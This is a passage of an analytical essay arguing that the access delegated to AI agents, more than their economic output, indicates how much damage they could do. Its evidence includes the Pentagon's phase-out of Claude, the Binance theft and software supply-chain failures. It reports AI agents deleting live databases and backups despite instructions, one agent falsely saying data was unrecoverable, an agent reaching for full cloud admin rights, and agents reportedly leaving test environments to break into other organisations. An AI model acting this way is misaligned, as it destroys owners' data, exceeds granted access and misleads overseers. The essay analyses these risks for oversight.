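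Automated review probably makes organisational loss less likely because it doesn't get tired, but it may do less to prevent widespread disruption. A tired programmer's mistake affects one company, whereas a gap in an automated reviewer affects every customer who uses it, and they may all discover it at once.

### Whether authority has grown faster than output

Authority does seem to have grown faster than measured output. The table sets several measures from 2025 and 2026 side by side.

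| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools for agents | January 2025 to February 2026 | About 36-fold |
| Public servers that can make payments | January 2025 to February 2026 | About 34-fold |
| Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent | January to June 2026 | More than fivefold |
| US output per hour worked | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The Codex figure comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI staff and outside economists analyzed usage data. They found that people were using agents for much more than casual experiments. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in under six months.

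The comparison in the table is weaker than it looks because almost anything new grows faster than a national economy. Anthropic released the MCP standard in November 2024, so the count of tools began near zero then, even though many agents already had other ways to connect to software. Publishing a tool has also become very easy. Stein found signs that AI had helped write 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Some of the growth therefore reflects this ease, whether or not anyone gives the tools access to something valuable.

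Codex use also started small. In the four weeks that Johnston and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI itself. This supports the integration view's description of most of the economy, but it also means that a minority of users have delegated most of the authority.

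A fair test would track the same agents for several years and compare their reachable value with the value their work adds. Nobody seems to collect the first figure, and national accounts don't separate out the second. The existing data cannot show whether people are extending authority faster than agents are becoming useful, because usefulness has been rising quickly too. They do show that national output figures have hardly changed while people gave agents many more ways to act.

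That gap is likely because agents get their access at the start of a project, as the insurer's agents did, while output is limited by the slowest step in the work. Johnston and colleagues cite research on coding tools which found that large gains on single tasks led to smaller gains in final output, because later steps still depend on people.

The evidence is mixed on whether people extend that access only after a system has proved reliable, as the integration view expects. Automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience, and agents do most of their work on tasks that people can easily check. But a fifth of beginners' sessions ran without any manual approval, and people who start using these products now get automated approval from the beginning, so they rely on the company's tests of its automated reviewer rather than their own experience with the agent.

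### Access that nobody granted

Even a perfect inventory would list only granted access, which somebody has permitted, and would leave out obtained access, which a capable system gains without permission. The boundary between the two is less clear than it sounds.

Some access was neither granted nor refused because nobody thought about it. Gomes and McPeak note that agents on a programmer's own machine often run near files and credentials, and have access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. If the programmer left a key to the company's main database in a text file last year, an agent that can read the file can use the key, even though nobody decided to let it into the database. An inspector should search the machine for such keys and list each one as if someone had granted it.

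An agent's ability to grant permissions is also easy to underestimate. In an example from Anthropic's account of its automated check, someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the entire cloud account, and the check stopped it. The broader role would have done the job, so this may have been just a careless shortcut. But an inventory that listed the agent as "able to assign roles" would have badly understated its authority, because the agent could have used that ability to give itself, or anyone else, every other right in the account.

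The agents in these cases already had some access to the system. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations within the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

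The organisations whose systems the agents entered could not have found this danger by listing their own agents' rights, because the agents belonged to somebody else. A company that has never deployed an AI agent can be exposed in the same way, depending on how secure its computers are and how capable and well contained other people's agents are. A regulator that combined the inventories of every firm in a country could still miss this exposure.

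## Testing how quickly access can be withdrawn

How much harm an AI system can do depends partly on how long it keeps its access after something goes wrong. The integration view assumes that people can end light use of AI quickly and cheaply. Two events in 2026 tested how quickly large organisations could withdraw access. The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance while its staff worked out how to cut them off.

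### Why light use should be easy to end

The argument that firms could easily withdraw AI agents' access starts from why they grant it. A firm gives an agent access because it expects the agent to earn or save money, and extends that access if the agent does. If AI still adds little to output, most firms have found few tasks where delegating authority is profitable. They also still employ the people who did the work before and have the tools those people used.

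An owner who loses little by removing an AI system can also act on suspicion alone, as the maintenance agent's owner could. On this view, the danger from AI systems grows with firms' dependence on them. Firms would have to rely on these systems in thousands of important places before the systems could do enormous damage, and by then their work would show up in sales and GDP.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but which people still regard as normal. They distinguish inventing a method, building products from it, and diffusion, meaning people's adoption of those products, and say each happens at its own pace. In safety-critical work, they expect diffusion to trail what the technology can do by decades, because institutions, organisations and regulators change slowly. In slides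 that draw on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and argues that evaluating a model does not reveal whether a product built on it is useful.

Liability is one of the things that limit how much authority firms give AI agents. Suppose the agent saves the payroll firm $20,000 a year, and a serious failure would empty the furniture maker's $3 million account. If the payroll firm had to repay all of it, the agent would be worth using only if the chance of such a failure were below 0.67% a year. A careful firm would want good evidence of that, or would cap the payments the agent can make. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise dropped out after serious accidents while the more cautious Waymo continued.

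Liability restrains a firm only to the extent that the firm bears the loss. Many service contracts cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees, which would be $60,000 for the payroll firm. Under that cap, the agent would be worth using for the payroll firm unless the yearly chance of disaster exceeded 33%, and the furniture maker, which never chose the agent, would carry nearly all the risk. A firm also cannot repay more than it owns, so liability restrains firms least when one fault could harm thousands of clients at once.

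The argument that firms grant authority where it is profitable has another gap. Extra access, such as the payroll agent's second client account, is so easy to grant that a firm may do it for a tiny benefit.

### Hulten's theorem and large losses

A theorem Charles Hulten proved in 1978 gives a precise version of the argument that losing a small input reduces output only slightly. In an efficient economy, a small percentage change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If AI developers' sales equalled 2% of GDP and their systems became 1% less productive, output would fall by 0.02%.

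Although sales overstate how much value developers add, they are the right measure here because a fault in a model wastes time on the rented computers that run it as well as the developer's own work.

Losing half of all AI is equivalent to a long series of tiny percentage losses that add up to 69% (the natural logarithm of 2). Hulten's rule therefore gives a loss of 0.02 × 0.69, or 1.4% of output. At its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grows by that much in about four months.

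That calculation assumes AI's share stays at 2% throughout. But when something becomes scarce and people cannot easily replace it, its price rises faster than its quantity falls. People then spend a larger share of their income on it, and each further loss costs more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to cover such effects. In its simplest form, the corrected rule is

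**change in output ≈ λ × s + ½ × λ′ × s²**

Here λ is the input's sales share, *s* is the shock, and λ′ is how much the share changes for each unit of the shock, with all changes in logarithms. The first term is Hulten's. The second is negligible for a 1% shock but grows with the square of the shock. The size of λ′ depends mainly on how easily users can switch to something else.

Oil is the best-known case. Its price has risen rapidly before almost every US recession, and the damage seems larger than the oil industry's size would explain, as Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that these nonlinear effects almost triple the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

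A small model shows how much ease of replacement matters. Suppose an economy produces its output from AI and everything else, and AI's share is 2%. Let *x* be the fraction of the AI that remains after a loss, and *Y* the fraction of output that remains. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard tool in economics, sets

**Y = (0.02 × x^ρ + 0.98)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

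The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users switch between AI and other methods. If AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to everything else, people use σ% less of it relative to everything else. An elasticity of 2 means users can easily go back to older methods, while 0.2 means they hardly can.

With an elasticity of 0.2, ρ is −4. If the economy loses half its AI, *x* is 0.5 and *x*⁻⁴ is 16. The bracket is 0.32 + 0.98 = 1.30, and raising it to the power −¼ gives 0.937, so output falls 6.3%. If the economy loses 90% of its AI, *x*⁻⁴ is 10,000, the bracket is about 201, and output falls 73%.

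| AI lost | Output lost, Hulten's rule | Output lost, elasticity 2 | Output lost, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 73% |

AI's share of spending explains the last column. When the economy loses half its AI, buyers who find it this hard to replace increase their spending on what remains from 2% of income to about 25%. With an elasticity of 2, AI's share falls instead, because buyers turn to other things. For the 50% case, the corrected rule with its squared term gives a loss of 3.2%, which is closer to the true figure than Hulten's 1.4% but only half of it. Estimating very large losses therefore requires the whole function.

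A smaller share offers little protection when AI is hard to replace. If AI's share were 0.5% instead of 2%, losing 90% of AI input at an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 would still cut output by 63%.

Real losses would probably be smaller than that, because people would improvise, and the model keeps the elasticity fixed no matter how desperate they become. The American economy worked without these tools in 2022, so it could lose most of its output by giving them up only if it had first dismantled the older ways of working.

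The argument that access is easy to revoke is therefore strong for early AI use. Most firms use AI lightly and their staff remember how to do the work, which puts them close to the column for elasticity 2. Mature use could move them towards 0.2. The insurer that rebuilt its claims process had 100 clerks, who could settle 10,000 claims a month the old way and 13,000 with agents. If it removed the agents the next year, it would settle 23% fewer claims. If the number of clerks had fallen to 30 by then, with agents doing the rest of the work, removing the agents would cut the total to 3,000 claims, a fall of 77%. The agents' fees might be the same small part of the insurer's costs in both cases.

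Neither AI's share of output nor an ordinary outage would reveal which situation an economy was in. In the table, all three columns start from the same 2%, and they differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point when a tenth of the AI disappears. Finding out would require checking whether firms still have the staff and tools to work without AI, or switching AI off for long enough to see.

A firm that loses an AI system can do little about it the same day, but within six months it can hire people, buy a rival product or revive an old one. The elasticity is therefore lower for a sudden withdrawal than for a planned one, and a long phase-out, like the Pentagon's in 2026, is one way to raise it.

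### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 27 February, President Trump directed US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that would restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted them for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026). Its own staff still had six months to stop using a product that officials had called a danger to national security.

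The Pentagon contract that Anthropic announced in July 2025 was worth $200 million, or about 0.0006% of a year's US output. If access is easy to withdraw, the Pentagon should have been able to drop Claude with little trouble.

Many staff did not want to stop using Claude. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes some who thought it better than the alternatives and were slow to give it up. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. The software company Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, a system that supplies intelligence analysis and helps with targeting, and would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take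 12 to 18 months.

Active operations complicated the change. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved sooner. On 20 March, a Marine colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

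According to Vincent, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. That was about five weeks after the end-of-August target and a little over seven months after the order.

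These seven months are weaker evidence against the integration view than they seem. The Pentagon finished well ahead of Saunders's forecast. Much of the delay came from its own procedures, which slow down all software. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another was simple. The time went into rebuilding and re-approving everything around the model. Some people also delayed because they expected a settlement and had good reason not to remove a tool they might soon reinstall.

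The seven months therefore measure how long a large organisation took to stop using a product while carrying on with its work, not how quickly it could have cut the connection in an emergency. Nobody at the Pentagon claimed that Claude was doing damage each day it stayed in use, so the Pentagon didn't have to accept the disruption of removing it overnight.

Kahn also explained that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, in tightly controlled parts of the classified network. It had no connection to what she calls "effectors", so it could not launch a weapon. Claude still had a part in decisions because analysts read its summaries, which could have misled them, but it could not act by itself on anything outside the network. The Pentagon had come to depend on a system with little delegated authority, the reverse of the furniture maker and its payroll agent.

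This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Claude entered classified networks in late 2024 and was supporting a war within about a year and a half, much sooner than a lag of decades would imply. But the Pentagon had let Claude read and summarise, but not fire weapons, so its authority had not expanded as quickly as its use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leads one to expect this kind of caution from a safety-critical institution.

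The Pentagon still came to depend on a single model, which Michael called a mistake. The case shows that people can find a system hard to give up even when it accounts for a negligible share of output, so low value added is weaker evidence that a system would be easy to remove. The staff who resisted did so for their own reasons, without prompting from Claude. If a misaligned system were popular with its users, their resistance could likewise delay its removal by months, without any action by the system.

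Other AI models replaced Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by September staff were also using xAI's Grok. Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had an incentive to describe the switch as a success, just as the staff who complained in the spring had reasons to defend the tool they knew. Even if he is right, the Pentagon showed only that it could replace one company's AI with another's. Carlsmith thinks similar training might cause models from different companies to share a fault, and switching between them would not remove it. Only the few tasks that went back to Excel tested whether staff could work without AI, and one official described the wider change as wasteful.

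Kahn worries that people who have learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes will keep looking for those mistakes after switching to a model that makes different ones. An organisation that quickly withdraws a suspect system may therefore check its replacement less well for a while.

The legal dispute raised the question of who else could withdraw an AI system. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Once an organisation depends on a model, the developer's power to restrict or stop it becomes a threat. A military customer can protect itself, for example by running its own copy of a model that the developer cannot reach, but it then loses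 an outside party who might notice a fault and shut the model down.

### The Binance theft

At Binance, people had to stop a theft already in progress. The case shows how long a rich and experienced company took to end unauthorised access to its money. The thieves were human (the FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it), so the case provides no evidence about how likely an AI system is to turn against its owners.

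*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency. In September, a fake recruiter got another engineer to open a malicious file. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to send orders to the service that authorises payments from the wallets.

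The attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes. The first transactions moved almost $400 million, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. Those transfers alerted Binance, but while it investigated, $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the platform, and some 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reported that the withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, which works out to an average loss of about $26 million a minute.

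More than nine-tenths of the money left after earlier transfers had alerted the company to the theft. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to develop special procedures for revoking access and authorisations during the attack. Its security team had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year, so it knew the threat and took it seriously, but it had not prepared a way to cut off that particular route to its money.

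As with the maintenance agent, a limit on the rate of transfers would have helped more than a faster response. If the payment service had refused to send out more than $100 million an hour, the thieves could have taken at most $400 million in four hours. But an exchange sometimes has to pay out large sums to customers quickly, and a customer blocked by the limit might take their business elsewhere. Binance said afterwards that it had tightened the controls on its wallet service.

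By 3 November, Binance and other platforms had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the money, which left roughly $3.5 billion beyond reach. The first days mattered most, since Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October already put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses from an emergency fund and its own money.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argued that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. Segal runs Cybore, which makes software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls. The other steps were familiar, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He called the hack the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what attackers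 can do with the AI tools a company gives its own staff.

If the rest of the attack was conventional, as Segal's account suggests, the thieves might well have reached the wallet developers' computers another way, and it would be wrong to attribute the $6.34 billion loss to AI. But an internal AI tool helped outsiders move from one employee's computer to two more, and nobody would have predicted that risk from the tool's contribution to Binance's profits.

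Binance could presumably have given up the tool at little cost, as the integration view supposes. After 20 October, that would probably have achieved nothing, because the attackers no longer needed it. They controlled two more computers and soon had the credentials to use the payment service. Removing an AI system does not remove access already gained through it. If a misaligned system had created a new account for itself or copied a colleague's key, its owner would have to find and revoke those as well.

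To stop the theft, Binance had to stop much of its business. It suspended all deposits and withdrawals while it checked its security, so its customers could not get at their money either. Halting an action in progress is as disruptive as halting the service through which it runs, and Binance depended completely on its payment service, however little it needed the AI tool. The furniture maker would face the same choice on a smaller scale. To stop a runaway payroll agent, it might have to freeze its own bank account and leave its timber suppliers unpaid.

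The theft also bears on how far liability restrains firms. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance's co-CEO, He Yi, said in November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during its AI push that year. That does not establish that the looser permissions let the thieves in. But Binance relaxed its controls to adopt AI faster despite having so much to lose that it later had to promise its customers billions of dollars. This is the opposite of the slow extension of authority that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though one company's decision cannot refute their claim about firms in general.

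A misaligned AI system would be less dangerous than these thieves in some ways and more dangerous in others. The thieves had a clear motive, skill in deceiving people and ways of laundering the money, and a system with a payment credential might have none of these. But the thieves spent five months getting access before they emptied the first wallets in four minutes. An agent whose owner had already connected it to the payment service could start emptying wallets immediately.

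Cryptocurrency is an extreme case because its transfers are both fast and hard to reverse. Four hours would be quick enough for many other delegated tasks. But Stein found that the number of agent tools that pay in cryptocurrency is growing, which is a reason to expect more cases where four hours is too slow.

### Removing a product and stopping an action

The time it takes to remove a product and the time it takes to stop an action in progress depend on different things.

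| | Removing Claude from the Pentagon | Stopping the Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to end | Staff's use of a product | Transfers already under way |
| Time taken | A little over seven months | Nearly four hours |
| Main causes of delay | Security approvals, rebuilding software, reluctant users | Working out how to revoke access |
| Cost of delay | Small, since the model was doing its job | About $26 million a minute |

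How quickly people need to withdraw access depends on how quickly harm can happen. Seven months was acceptable for the Pentagon, but four hours was disastrous for Binance. An agent with payment rights may be able to cause harm within minutes.

The integration view relies on being able to remove the product. Most firms could indeed give up their AI tools in 2026 without great loss, and even the Pentagon, which liked Claude and moves slowly, gave it up within a year. That is reassuring if people come to distrust a system before it has done anything. It is also the right comparison for a government wondering whether society could still choose to use less AI.

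The authority view depends on how long it takes to stop an action in progress, and it has the stronger evidence on that point. Light use does not shorten this delay and might lengthen it, because a firm has little reason to rehearse the emergency shutdown of a tool it rarely uses.

Being able to remove an agent easily helps when there is a warning, but the warning has to identify the system at risk. Binance found the infected computer in June and dealt with it, but had no sign then that it should also prepare a way to shut off the wallet service. An owner who wants protection without a warning has to arrange it in advance, through payment limits, expiring credentials, and a tested procedure for revoking them. These measures cost about the same whether the agent adds a lot of value or almost none.

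The two delays become connected as AI use matures. Once a firm's staff can no longer do the work, suspending an agent becomes expensive, so managers will want stronger evidence and take longer to decide while the harm continues. For loss of control, this connection matters more than the speed of any one transfer. People might be able to switch off a misaligned system but keep delaying because they could not manage without it, as some Pentagon staff did with a tool that mostly summarised documents.

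## Comparing both indicators with damage that has occurred

Software suppliers had deep access to other organisations' computers long before anyone sold an AI agent. Several have caused, or nearly caused, damage far beyond their own businesses, and their failures can be used to test both indicators. Suppose an official had ranked every software product by danger the day before a failure, once by its supplier's sales and once by the access it held. The better indicator would have put the product that failed nearer the top. Sales are used here in place of value added, which few software firms publish, and this slightly favours the economic indicator.

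### Four failures in ordinary software

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one fault can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to GeekWire. Repairing a machine meant restarting it in a special mode and deleting a file. If each repair took 15 minutes, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a year's work for a thousand people. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the outage hit one in four Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines on the list.

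In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through the update system of M.E.Doc, software that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. It then spread by itself, collecting passwords from each computer it infected, and reached companies that had only one office in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Russian intelligence hackers hid a backdoor, a secret way in, inside Orion updates that up to 18,000 customers installed from March 2020. They used it to spy on about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, and nobody noticed until December.

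XZ Utils is a free file-compression program found on most Linux computers. A single volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped him for more than two years, gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 added a backdoor to the login service of some Linux systems. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the cause. Few servers had installed the new versions by then.

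| | CrowdStrike (2024) | NotPetya and M.E.Doc (2017) | SolarWinds (2020) | XZ Utils (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's annual revenue | $3.06 billion | Unknown; a small family firm | About $1 billion | None |
| Access | Windows kernel, with automatic updates | Automatic updates inside Ukrainian firms | Monitoring of whole networks | Login service on some Linux systems |
| Damage | $1.7–5.4 billion | About $10 billion | No reliable total | Almost none |
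| Damage as a share of GDP | 0.006–0.018% (US) | 0.012% (world); up to 0.5% (Ukraine) | Perhaps 0.005% (US) | About zero |
| Time to recover | Days | About ten days at Maersk | Nine months to notice, then months of cleaning up | Five weeks to notice, then days |

The damage figures are rough. The higher CrowdStrike estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers only Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, and Parametrix sells insurance against such outages. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected published estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998. He used $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike because the higher figure fitted badly with what insurers expected to pay. For NotPetya he used the White House's $10 billion rather than a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation RAND. The SolarWinds percentage is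 based on a guess that each of the 109 organisations spent $10 million on the clean-up.

CrowdStrike's revenue was $3.06 billion in the year to January 2024, so the outage cost between 0.6 and 1.8 times the company's annual revenue. That is far below the ratio for the payroll agent, which could lose a thousand times its yearly price. The ratio for M.E.Doc was much higher than CrowdStrike's. Even if its maker, a small family firm, had earned an implausible $100 million a year, the damage would have been 100 times its revenue.

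A ranking by sales would have been a poor guide to the risk from any of the four products. It would have started with companies such as Walmart. CrowdStrike was too small for the Fortune 500, but its update disrupted a quarter of those companies. XZ Utils would not have appeared in the ranking.

A ranking by access would have identified the risk from CrowdStrike and SolarWinds much better than a ranking by contribution to GDP, because their products needed deep access to work. Microsoft also addressed access after the CrowdStrike outage, promising to encourage security products that do not rely on the kernel, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024).

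M.E.Doc and XZ Utils would have been harder to identify as risks. One was an accounting program and the other compressed files, so an inspector who listed their official permissions would have passed over both. M.E.Doc was dangerous because its updates were installed inside thousands of firms, and NotPetya did most of its damage with passwords it stole after arriving. XZ Utils could reach the login service only because some Linux distributors had connected the two through a third program. To find these risks, an inspector would have had to ask what each program's updates could change and which other programs loaded it. Few organisations had a full inventory of access that recorded this.

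### AI agents that deleted live data

The AI cases so far are smaller and simpler. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a live system in December, interrupting a customer service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineer, who had broader permissions than expected, rather than the AI. Since the dispute here is about access, Amazon's explanation supports the authority view.

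*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The company was a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and its backups. In July, Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

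Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish reality show in October. The agent's owner had given it access to the production server, and the backup failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere after losing what TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described as "hundreds of days" of work.

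The price of the tool would not have predicted any of these losses, because a coding agent usually costs its user between nothing and a few hundred dollars a month. The useful questions were whether the agent could delete live data and whether it could also reach the backups, since a backup limits the loss only if the agent cannot delete it.

In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That was too fast for the user to step in.

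Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, so it gains from alarming its customers, but companies also have reasons to keep such accidents quiet. None of the accidents described above caused more than organisational loss. They resemble CrowdStrike's fault, an error by a tool with too much reach, more than the deliberate attacks on M.E.Doc and SolarWinds.

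### What cyber losses scale with

Researchers have also studied thousands of ordinary incidents, which are less likely to mislead than a few memorable cases. Most use reports of cyber losses collected by the company Advisen to examine how the cost changes with the victim's revenue or the number of records exposed. A record is one person's data, such as a patient's file or a customer's card details, so the count is a fair measure of how much the intruder or faulty program could reach.

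The studies fit equations in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that a 10% rise in the number of records goes with a rise of about 5% in cost.

| Study | Incidents | Cost measured | Coefficient on records | Coefficient on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theriot and Gowan | 115 | Immediate response | 0.518 | 0.244 |
| Theriot and Gowan | 698 | Later costs, such as lawsuits | 0.272 | 0.130 |
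| Theriot and Gowan | 371 | Fines and judgments | 0.199 | 0.150 |
| Jorion and Freund | 1,101 | Total | 0.32 | Not in this equation |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 3,705 | Direct costs to the firm | Not in this equation | 0.231 |

Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, started with 2,983 data breaches and modelled each kind of cost separately. In their equation for immediate costs, a breach with ten times as many records costs about 3.3 times as much (10 to the power 0.518), while a victim with ten times the revenue pays about 1.75 times as much. They conclude that the number of records is the strongest predictor of cost. Jorion and Freund (2023), in *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, found that the number of records alone explained 29% of the variation in cost, and that adding other features of the firm and the breach raised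 this only to 36%.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, examined US cyber incidents of all kinds, including privacy violations and system failures. A firm with 100 times the revenue of another could expect to lose only about 2.9 times as much in an incident. Revenue alone explained 9% of the variation in losses. Cost also rose by about 2.6% for each additional firm that the same incident affected, so the number of organisations an incident reaches matters as well as how far it reaches into each one.

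Company size does help predict which companies will have an incident. Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve, found that larger establishments and those of publicly traded companies were more likely to be targeted. An insurer should therefore use its customers' revenue to predict the number of claims, but the number of records is a better guide to the cost of a claim.

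These results only partly support the access view. The equations use the victim's revenue, not that of the product that failed, so the studies do not test the value added by an AI tool. Researchers also count the records an intruder took, whereas an inventory lists what an intruder could take. Every study leaves much of the variation unexplained. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) reports that estimates of incident costs vary widely and that organisations collect the data inconsistently.

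Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, examined more than 12,000 events and put the cost of a typical one at 0.4% of the victim's annual revenue, compared with the 5% that firms may lose to fraud, according to Security Magazine. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) gives this low cost as a reason firms spend little on prevention. For the furniture maker, with sales of $20 million, 0.4% would be $80,000.

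But averages are a poor guide to extreme cases like the furniture maker, whose account held $3 million. In the data Aldasoro and colleagues used, the median incident cost $117,000, but a few enormous losses raised the mean to $10.4 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied the 103 largest incidents since 2015 and found costs ranging from 0.1% of the victim's revenue to almost 100 times its revenue. A firm whose reachable value is many times its revenue, as is often true of payroll companies and exchanges, should not plan around the typical case.

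Aldasoro and colleagues also found that malicious incidents cost about 66% less than other kinds on average, but that they cost more than other kinds among the most expensive 0.5% of incidents. Firms stop most attackers early, and the few who get through can choose the most damaging action. The AI accidents of 2025 and 2026 were mistakes, so they may be a poor guide to how much damage a misaligned system could do if it chose when to act.

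### The case against the precedents

The four software failures are on the list because something went wrong. Thousands of other suppliers, including makers of printer drivers, antivirus programs and video games, can also send automatic updates into important systems, and nearly all do so for years without a disaster.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found four catastrophes, each costing about $1 billion or more. If 1,000 suppliers had access deep enough to cause one, each would have roughly a 0.08% chance of doing so in a year, or less than 1% over ten years. An official who predicted that every one of them would cause a catastrophe within ten years would be wrong about more than 99% of them. Similarly, if a million AI agents had permission to delete live data, Cyera's 188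 cases would amount to about one for every 5,000 agents.

This objection is sound, and it rules out using access to predict when something will happen. Access can still help rank possible harm. Engineers judge a dam partly by how many people live below it, though most dams never fail, and they inspect a dam above a city more often than one above a field. An access inventory likewise shows how much harm a failure could do. The official also needs evidence about how likely failure is, such as how the supplier tests its updates, and neither indicator provides that.

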